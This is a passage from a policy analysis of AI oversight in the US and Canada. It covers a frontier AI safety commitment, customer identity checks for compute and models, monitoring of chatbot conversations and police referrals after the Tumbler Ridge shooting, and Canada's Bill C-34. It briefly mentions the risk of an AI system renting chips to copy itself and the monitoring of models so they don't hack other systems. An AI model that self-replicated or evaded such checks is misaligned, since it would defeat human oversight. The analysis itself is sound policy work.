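| Internal controls | Monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
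| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The commitment creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the Federal Trade Commission may be able to act against a company that misleads the public about its promises. According to its text, turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

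How much the audits will achieve depends on details that are still missing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, and the six will work out standards together. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before the auditor has examined anything. The Illinois law will at least make yearly audits a legal duty, but not for some time.

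The commitment places no duties on users. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* mention customers only as people whose trust the companies want to earn, and do not require companies to identify their users or report them to anyone.

Still, a company that promises to monitor its models "during training and deployment" has to watch what they do while people are using them. Under OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6, for example, a larger model reviews the conversation in higher-risk cases and can withhold the answer. If the clinic's app ran on such a model, a patient's questions could go to an automated reviewer and perhaps into the records that an auditor samples. Nothing in the quoted passages limits this, though the commitment doesn't require it.

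### The government as a customer

The government can also put pressure on a developer by deciding what to buy. A buyer doesn't need regulatory power over a company to reject its terms, and a large enough buyer can change how the company treats everyone else. Ropes & Gray gives the example of California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to companies that sell to the state. The firm thinks such standards can quickly become what the wider market expects.

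The Pentagon has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. The administration has gone to federal court to defend its effort to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a step beyond declining to buy from it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* links the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which it would provide AI for classified systems. It adds that OpenAI signed a contract for such work the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

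Labelling a supplier a risk can affect more companies than cancelling its contract does. A defence contractor has a reason to avoid a supplier that its main customer calls a risk, even for work unrelated to weapons. A developer that sees a rival lose government business over contract terms may also be more willing to accept the government's requests about releases, although those are formally a separate matter.

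### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now has the equivalent of a licensing regime without a statute authorizing it. It says officials decide what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. It grants that no single step creates such a regime, but says the steps together do.

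The center opposes the administration politically, but people with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. The Cato Institute partly agrees. It has criticised the White House's case-by-case handling of models for lacking due process, but Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the September commitment as a step toward self-regulation. Cato evidently objects much less to promises by companies than to officials' decisions about particular models.

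The charge holds only if officials can say no and a company that goes ahead anyway has reason to fear consequences. The release of GPT-5.6 fits the first condition well. Officials asked OpenAI to wait, tested the model and commented on its customers, and the company delayed the public release until it believed they were satisfied.

The second condition depends on the export controls. The center says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is a fairly safe inference, since news of the request to OpenAI broke 13 days after the letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline. Kessler's July remark about the tools available against companies that don't follow the voluntary route makes the threat hard to deny.

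Some facts count against the charge. The arrangement seems to apply to only a few companies, and developers of open or less advanced models can release them without asking anyone. The critics also don't name a company that the government punished simply for skipping the review. Anthropic comes closest, but the government had reportedly tested Fable 5 and approved its release before ordering the restrictions. This weakens the claim that companies must cooperate to release a model, but it also suggests that cooperating doesn't protect them much. A company with a formal licence can usually expect notice, reasons and an appeal before it loses the licence, whereas Anthropic got a letter on a Friday afternoon.

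The administration argues that this approach avoids what the June order calls "overly burdensome regulation" while getting secure technology into use quickly. The argument has some merit. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, and a formal approval process would very likely have taken longer. Officials can also change a test as soon as models become capable of a new kind of attack, while a legislature may take years to change a number in a law. The government also had no rule to repeal when it no longer wanted to restrict GPT-5.6.

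Officials don't need to hide their criteria for choosing trusted partners to get these advantages. The center imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. It doesn't claim that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it, and the public might never learn of it. The center also fears secret demands about what models may say, which would raise concerns under the constitutional rule against informal government pressure on speakers. Officials could address much of this with little delay by publishing their criteria and giving a short written reason for each refusal.

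The center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it asks Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. It therefore disagrees with the administration mostly about who grants the power and who can check it.

Customers would benefit most from going to court. OpenAI agreed to the limited release and could negotiate with cabinet members about when the limits would end. The businesses waiting for GPT-5.6 had not agreed to the limits and had no way to learn why they weren't on the list. Legion LegalTech at least had a government letter to challenge, but a customer that OpenAI left out at the government's suggestion would first have to prove that the government had made a decision.

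## Identity checks on customers of computing power and AI models

Officials can't limit a model to certain customers unless the company selling it knows who they are. Anthropic didn't know its users' nationality in June 2026, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. Proposals for checking identity started with the few companies that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, but the checks have since reached people who only want to use one.

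### Companies that rent thousands of chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify who was renting their AI chips, which they had no duty to do at the time. The check would apply to customers using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies could add up each customer's use from billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. They would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the check.

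The customer would supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and a summary of how it planned to use the computing. It would also identify its key staff and everyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it, giving their home addresses, nationalities and government ID numbers. Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to confirm that the customer was a legal entity, and not an AI system renting chips to copy itself.

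The cloud company would report a customer that crossed the threshold to the government only if the customer also matched a "high-risk" profile. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, unclear funding, a request for far more computing than leading models need, and a board with significant ties to a country of concern. The last of these could describe an ordinary start-up founded by Chinese emigrants.

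The proposal leaves out the computing used to run finished models, so it would not have affected the clinic or its patients. But it mentions oversight of that computing as a possible future tool.

### The cloud rule of January 2024

Three months later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much broader check. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, not just those training large models.

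The rule began as a measure against hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. President Trump required the identity checks in an executive order on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI extended the programme to monitoring AI development. Cloud companies would have to tell the department whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. They would also have to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers.

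Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. This is why the rule covered only foreign customers. But a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for information, and most cloud companies at the time normally asked only for an email address and a payment method.

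Some companies and groups that commented on an early outline told the department that skilled hackers would get around the checks. The i2Coalition (2024), an internet industry group, had "grave concerns" about the full proposal, including its effect on people who value the privacy of their data.

The rule never took effect. In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's order, which had called for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks still had a basis in the 2021 order. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

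### The Cloud Security Act

In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, drafted a bill to make the department act. *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and to tell the intelligence agencies when a customer was associated with certain foreign entities.

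By June, Gottheimer had a Republican partner, John Moolenaar, and a bill that did not require cloud companies to verify their customers' identity. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that current law generally forbids these companies to give the government their customers' content or records. The new bill would let them voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Moolenaar nevertheless said in *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that it would "require" companies to verify their users' identity, which describes the January draft. The official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists changes to the exceptions for disclosing content and records, and to a section of definitions.

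The June bill is easier on cloud companies but not clearly easier on their customers. The January draft dealt with customers' identities, whereas the June bill's exception for content could let a company hand over what a customer had stored. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on June 30 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The check that export law now requires

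In November 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a customer check by regulation, without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to close the same rental loophole as the Remote Access Security Act. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

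A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far below the frontier, which fits a rule about China's access to chips in general.

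Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers are restricted companies. If the data center won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The questions concern where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, so individuals don't have to show identification. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the check also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. A fine-tuner in Singapore might therefore have to tell its data center about its own clients.

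The department may have lacked the authority to issue this rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from the bureau's long-standing advice on cloud computing. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute.

### Passports and selfies

AI companies also adopted their own checks. OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), and made some advanced models available only to those that passed. Under OpenAI's current policy, *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records, a person's physical government ID and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. The policy doesn't cover who stores the documents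 or for how long.

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for a physical ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes the company as limiting this to a "small number of cases". The policy now covers businesses as well, but the wording quoted in April by TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* mentioned only identity verification.

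Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. It promises not to train models on them and to use the data only to confirm who someone is, although a later passage also lets its partners use the data for fraud prevention. A user may get a request when opening "certain capabilities" or during "routine platform integrity checks". These triggers are too vague for users to know in advance whether they will need a passport.

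Neither company names a law that requires these checks. Anthropic mentions "legal obligations", and sanctions law bars American companies from serving certain people. That law gives companies a good reason to find out who their customers are, but it doesn't impose a general requirement to collect photos of their passports.

| Check | Who has to answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud rule | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposal that never took effect |
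| November 2026 chip rule | Data centers with advanced US chips, about their customers | Legal requirement |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody; it would permit reports about customers | Bill in Congress |
| OpenAI's verification | Organisations and people who want certain models or features | Company policy |
| Anthropic's verification | Some individual and business users | Company policy |

### What banks report and how much it helps

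Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on banking rules. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and another 21.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

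The tax service's criminal investigators searched this data in 94 percent of their cases, and in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, the main subject had at least one filing. But only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a filing. Bank reports evidently help more often with investigating known suspects than with finding new ones.

Few suspicious-activity reports seem to be useful to investigators. According to FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, including complex financial crime and international terrorism, the people under investigation appeared in about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4 percent of the total. The true share of useful reports is surely higher, because other agencies also search the data and a report may become useful years later.

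In a FinCEN survey, 91 percent of those who search the data called it valuable. But only about 1,400 people answered, and the agency warns that low response rates may limit the results. None of these figures shows how much crime the system prevents or how many honest customers banks report. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The Treasury is now trying to cut such costs. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN lists $10 billion in savings from deregulation among its achievements.

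The comparison with banking fits chip rental fairly well. A cloud company can compare a customer's running total of computing power with a threshold, much as a bank does with cash. Just as people split up deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a developer could spread its work over several cloud companies. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering and terrorism. Cloud companies would need a similar arrangement, and Egan and Heim worry that antitrust law could hinder it.

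The comparison with banks is much weaker for people who use models. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, but a request to find the flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from a security engineer or a thief, and nobody can tell which from a passport. A person rejected by OpenAI can also download an open-weight model and run it without an account, whereas a rejected bank customer will face the same checks at the next bank.

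Banks' duties also come from a statute, and a regulator enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that few banks complied with the reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. An AI company that checks identities under its own policy can relax or extend the checks by editing a help page.

### Fake accounts, real people

Identity checks should work best against anyone who needs many accounts, such as a laboratory copying a rival's model by distillation. If each person can verify only one account, a laboratory that wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand IDs and probably a thousand matching faces. A well-funded laboratory could still pay people to verify, or buy access through a respectable-looking business, but copying would become slower and more expensive. The one-account limit also makes it harder for a banned user to come back under another name.

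An identity check mostly serves to deter a person with a single dangerous request, or to give the police a name afterwards. It also lets the company compare a customer's name with a sanctions list, though a driving licence doesn't show who the customer works for. Neither company's policy page includes figures on how much abuse the checks have stopped, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The check on a business customer also stops at that business. If the clinic's app runs on an OpenAI model, someone at the clinic shows an ID, but OpenAI doesn't learn who the patient is. This protects the patient, but it also makes it easier to misuse models through apps. Preventing that would mean asking patients for their passports, and some would then keep quiet about the rash or something more serious. Anthropic says it will disclose verification data when valid legal process requires it.

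A company can collect less information about its customers. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a separate check on users' ages, in which another vendor deletes the images as soon as it has checked someone's age and tells Anthropic only whether the person passed. A similar design could confirm that each account belongs to a different real person, which would be enough to hinder mass copying but of little use to an investigator who wants a name.

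Storing IDs also creates a target for thieves. Persona checks ages for ChatGPT and estimates them from faces for Roblox, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of several companies. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026), the data Persona collects for Anthropic includes templates of facial geometry, which people can't change after a breach as they could a password.

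Some honest people will fail the checks. Both companies reject expired and digital IDs, and OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries. OpenAI's staff can't override a result or explain a decision, whereas Anthropic invites people who run out of attempts to contact it. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer had bought credits to try two new models but couldn't use either model. Another failed because of a blurry photo of a licence and then got an expired link on every retry. These are anecdotes, and OpenAI lets people who fail keep the access they already have, but that access becomes less useful each time a better model is released that requires the check.

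Once a company has its users' passports, it could also obey an order like the one in June by cutting off only foreigners. This would make such an order easier to issue, because the government could keep a product from foreigners without taking it away from Americans.

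## Monitoring conversations and reporting users to the police

An AI company can learn who its customers are through identity checks and what they type through monitoring, and in the most serious cases it may pass both to the police. The frontier statutes don't require this. OpenAI started doing it under its own rules, and after a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that would bring the practice partly under public control.

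### From an automated flag to a police referral

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), described how the company had handled the shooter's ChatGPT account. The process has four steps:

1. An automated system flags an account that may have broken the company's usage policy.
2. Human reviewers decide whether the user did break the policy, and whether the police should know.
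3. If the user broke the policy, the company can ban the account.
4. If the case also meets a higher threshold, the company refers it to the police.

A user can lose an account without being reported to the police. OpenAI's standard for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the law professor Michael Geist (2026) in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

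Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the US Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' messages to the government, but makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law also allows disclosure in an emergency. Neither law requires a company to use its exception, so the decision is left to the company. OpenAI's policy on disclosing user data, in effect since January 2026, closely follows the wording of the US exception.

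### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's system flagged the account in June 2025. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, though the exact messages are not public. About a dozen employees reviewed them, according to reporting that Van Dort cites. They saw no credible and imminent planning, so the company banned the account but did not tell the police.

The following February the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then contacted the police. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

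In the February 26 letter, O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI with difficult cases. The company has also made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means or the timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated system.

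According to the letter, OpenAI made some of these changes "several months" earlier, which would put them before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had criteria that the banned account would have met but did not apply them to it. Global News asked the company exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. In March, Sam Altman assured the minister that the company would review past cases again, which would correct any failure to apply the new criteria to them.

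It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that the police already knew the shooter well. They had made several mental-health calls to the home and had seized guns there, which were later returned to their lawful owner. But a report from OpenAI would have given them the new information that the shooter was describing gun violence to a chatbot, and they might have connected it with the earlier calls and the guns.

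### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and one in a million of them is planning violence. That makes 1,200 planners. Suppose also that a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which would be remarkably good for software that has to tell a threat from a crime novel. It produces:

- 1,200 × 0.99 ≈ 1,190 correct flags
- 1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000 false ones

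Only about one flagged user in a thousand is planning anything. Innocent users outnumber planners by a million to one, so even a detector with a tiny error rate flags far more innocent users than planners.

Human review helps a lot, but how much depends on how cautious the reviewers are. The rates below are hypothetical, like the rest of the example.

| Who reviews the flags | Planners referred to police | Innocent users referred | Correct referrals | Planners missed |
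|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| Reviewers who pass on 90% of planners and 1% of false flags | 1,069 | 12,000 | 1 in 12 | 131 |
| Stricter reviewers: 70% and 0.1% | 832 | 1,200 | 2 in 5 | 368 |
| Reviewers afraid of a fine: 98% and 10% | 1,164 | 120,000 | 1 in 100 | 36 |

Human review is affordable. At five minutes a flag, 1.2 million flags take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year. Accuracy is harder, because reviewers see the same words that fooled the detector. If a patient tells the clinic's app that they could kill the doctor who missed their melanoma, a reviewer at an AI company can't tell whether this is rage, a joke or a plan. Diab notes that professional threat assessors also look at a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons. An AI company has almost none of this information. Real reviewers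 may therefore do worse than assumed in the table.

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to the people flagged. Sending police to the homes of 12,000 innocent people is much worse than showing a helpline number to 1.2 million people who don't need one, which is only a nuisance. Van Dort accepts that police visits can startle people and escalate into serious harm.

### What Bill C-34 would require

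The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) on June 10, 2026. Much of the public argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also sets separate duties for chatbots.

The bill covers AI systems that hold adaptive, human-like conversations over the internet, are publicly accessible in Canada, and are *capable* of simulating a sustained relationship such as friendship or therapeutic support. The law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* expects this to reach general-purpose assistants, not just products sold as companions. It compares the definition with those in California's law on "companion chatbots" and Washington's on "AI companion chatbots", which also refer to human-like responses and a relationship sustained over several interactions.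 An assistant that only a company's own staff can use would probably fall outside the Canadian bill.

The duties apply only to chatbots with a "significant" number of users, and Cabinet sets that number by regulation. Cabinet can also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada, or exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose. Whoever operates the service must meet the duties, so if Cabinet designated the clinic's app, the app's operator would have to meet them even if it had never trained a model.

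If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure anyone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available.

The bill as introduced orders a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information they should hand over, but it does not require operators to report users to the police. The guidelines concern content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, so they do not cover suicide. The wording does not require the risk to be imminent, so it could cover many more conversations than OpenAI's old standard did, although the Commission is free to add that condition.

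Operators must also publish a safety plan with their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of times they did so. The regulator gets a fuller version that describes the circumstances of each notification. This is close to what Geist recommended instead of mandatory reporting.

The Commission has the same power as a superior court to summon witnesses and compel documents. Its inspectors need a warrant or consent to enter premises, but they can demand information without a warrant when they consider it necessary to check compliance. That information could include users' conversations, since the bill has a rule for keeping submitted chats confidential. The rule applies only if the operator has agreed with the user to keep the chats confidential, and the Commission can still disclose them in the public interest.

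The Commission can order an operator to comply and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Operators that defy its orders, obstruct it or mislead it commit an offence, with fines of up to C$20 million or 5 percent. A company that shows due diligence has a defence. None of these penalties applies directly to a decision not to call the police, because the guidelines on that decision are not binding.

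On December 5, 2026, the bill was before the heritage committee of the House of Commons, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year. The government has a majority and will decide which amendments survive, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Setting up the regulator would probably take another 18 months (Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*).

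### How a guideline could become a duty

Parliament is debating the bill openly, so passing it would not be scope creep. Some of its provisions, however, let officials widen it afterwards.

One of them requires operators to take any further measures that the Commission sets by regulation for situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. On a plain reading, notifying the police could be such a measure, but the rest of the bill suggests otherwise. It leaves notification to guidelines, and tells the minister to review the Act within three years and recommend "whether an obligation should be imposed" to notify the police. That instruction would be odd if the Commission could already impose one. A court might well conclude that the Commission lacks this power, but Parliament could settle the question now by adding a sentence to the bill.

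Before issuing the police guidelines, the Commission must consult the federal Privacy Commissioner and explain any advice it rejects. The bill doesn't extend that requirement to regulations on crisis measures, where a binding duty would appear. It does require the Commission to publish drafts of those regulations, accept comments, and take privacy and free expression into account.

### For and against a legal threshold

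Van Dort wants companies to have a legal duty to report dangerous users. At present, each company decides for itself whether to tell the police, and no public authority has set the standard. The proposal is modeled on American law on child sexual abuse material. Providers that learn of such material must report it to a national tipline, which passes it to the police, but they have no duty to search for it. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report. Under Van Dort's proposal, a similar tipline would receive threats of serious violence, and experts would decide which ones the police should see.

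Taylor Owen of McGill University, who advises the government on online safety, says that leaving companies alone doesn't protect anyone's privacy, because they already monitor conversations and the public doesn't know how or on what terms (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, also supports legislation but thinks any threshold would have to be very narrow.

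Diab rejects the comparison with existing reporting duties. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material they find. An abusive image is evidence of a crime that has happened, whereas a violent message is at most a clue to one that might. A company that could be held liable for not reporting would tend to report anything ambiguous, as in the last row of the table, and the police would have to assess it. Such duties can produce a very large number of reports, as with American banks, which file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with the police and health professionals.

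Geist worries about where a duty would stop, because a rule for chatbots would presumably extend to the emails, text messages and stored documents that technology companies also handle. C-34 avoids some of this by exempting private messages on social media. The result is slightly strange, because two friends could discuss an attack in a private chat outside the bill's duties, but if one of them typed the same words to a covered chatbot, it would trigger an interruption.

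Other people think the bill asks too little. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Global News that it was an important first step whose value depends on the details. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide in July 2025, is suing OpenAI in California and wants "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm and independent safety audits. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT first suggested getting help but later agreed with her daughter that helplines could feel dangerous. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the worst failure was what the chatbot told a user in distress, which a rule about calling the police would not have fixed.

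### A body to screen reports

An independent body could screen companies' reports before they reach the police. Diab describes a proposal for a digital safety commission staffed by trained threat assessors, similar to the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports and decides which ones to forward. Ministers have apparently considered something similar. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, the AI minister's talks with Altman reportedly covered having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations before anyone notified the police.

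In the example above, the ordinary reviewers passed on 1,069 planners and 12,000 innocent users. If expert screeners then forwarded 90 percent of the planners and 5 percent of the innocent users, the police would receive about 960 correct referrals and 600 false ones. More than half of the visits would be justified, but the screeners would miss another hundred or so planners.

Diab objects that the screeners would still be working from fragments of text, and that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations to supply them. Letting the screeners check police and health records would remedy the first problem. At Tumbler Ridge, that might have connected the chats with the guns and the hospital stays. But a false flag from a chatbot could then give a government body access to an innocent person's medical file.

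C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would write the guidelines. Companies would still decide individual cases and contact the RCMP themselves.

The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has proposed that a judge, rather than a government body, decide whether officials may obtain personal information. Requiring a judge's approval offers users the strongest protection once the police have a suspect. It can't replace a company's first report, though, because the police won't ask a judge for a conversation they don't know about.

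### Objections under the Canadian Charter

Section 8 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, protects people from unreasonable search or seizure. Hannaford (2026), in a paper for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that wants Parliament to reject the bill, cites several Supreme Court rulings on it. Hannaford uses them against age checks on social media, but three of them bear at least as closely on chatbots:

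- *R. v. Duarte* (1990): the state can't avoid the limits on secret electronic surveillance by relying on intermediaries.
- *R. v. Spencer* (2014): police need a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider would hand it over voluntarily.
- *R. v. Marakah* (2017): the sender of a text message keeps a reasonable expectation of privacy in it when it is on someone else's device.

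Luke Neilson, the centre's vice-president, argues in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that if companies refer conversations to the police out of fear of penalties, the police will receive private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

Section 8 restrains the state, however, and a company that calls the police on its own judgment is not obviously acting for the state. The section 8 argument gets stronger as the government specifies more closely when companies must call and what they must hand over, because the company then more closely resembles the intermediary in *Duarte*. A mandatory duty is therefore easier to challenge than C-34's guidelines. Even the guidelines could conflict with *Spencer* if they direct companies to supply a user's identity without a warrant. A threshold confined to real emergencies would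 be the easiest to defend, but the bill's wording doesn't yet guarantee one.

The centre's account of the bill is less reliable than its account of the case law. Neilson writes that chatbots would have to refer *conversations* to crisis services, which might include the RCMP. The bill requires them to direct the *user* to such a service, and nothing in that section requires them to send anyone a transcript. Hannaford's argument that the bill requires large-scale monitoring is stronger. A chatbot can't break off the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide unless software checks every message for it, even though one section says operators need not proactively search for "harmful content", a defined term that covers things like incitement to violence. The model already has to process each message to answer it, so it could do this check without any employee reading the conversation or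 the company's reviewers receiving a record. The bill neither requires nor encourages that more private design.

Section 2(b) of the Charter protects freedom of expression. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects Charter rights, this freedom covers nearly all attempts to convey meaning but not violence or threats of violence. It therefore gives little protection to a person making a genuine threat, and the free-expression objection mostly concerns people who are writing fiction, role-playing or just angry. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association expects companies to over-comply, to the harm of their users, because the duties are so broad.

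The drafting gives some support to that fear. Under a clause in the bill, social media companies' main duty does not require them to adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The chatbot duties on harmful content and crises have no such clause. The association thinks even the social media version is too weak and wants the bill to prohibit such measures outright. The government can place reasonable limits on Charter rights if it can justify them, and preventing killings is about as strong a justification as it could offer. The rules are different under American search law and the EU's ban on general monitoring.

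### Whether people will confide less

Both Diab and Neilson predict that people who think a chatbot might report them will stop discussing difficult subjects with it. Diab is thinking mainly of people working through painful emotions, and Neilson also of those who ask about extremism, crime or history. This could be the largest harm from monitoring, since it would affect everyone, not just the few thousand people whom a company wrongly refers to the police. It could also make monitoring counterproductive, if people with violent or suicidal thoughts hide them from a system that might have steered them toward help.

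Neither of them offers data. Osman reports a poll in which 83 percent of Canadians worried about AI and their privacy, and a separate survey in which only 40 percent believed that businesses respect their privacy rights, against 62 percent for the government. But these figures measure how people feel, and people routinely keep using services they distrust. To show a chilling effect, a researcher would have to compare what people ask before and after they learn of the monitoring, ideally alongside a group that never learned of it.

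AI companies have the records for such a comparison. C-34 would let accredited researchers obtain some company data, including figures behind the safety plans, but the inventories they can request data from exclude the content of conversations. This protects the patient who confided in the app. It also means that outsiders could count how many users a company reported to the police, but would struggle to find out how many had stopped confiding in the app.

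## How far existing US statutes reach

The US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so federal officials who want to widen oversight must rely on older statutes. Besides the export-control statute behind the June letter to Anthropic, the main candidates are the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Federal Trade Commission Act.

### How a court checks an agency's authority

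Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

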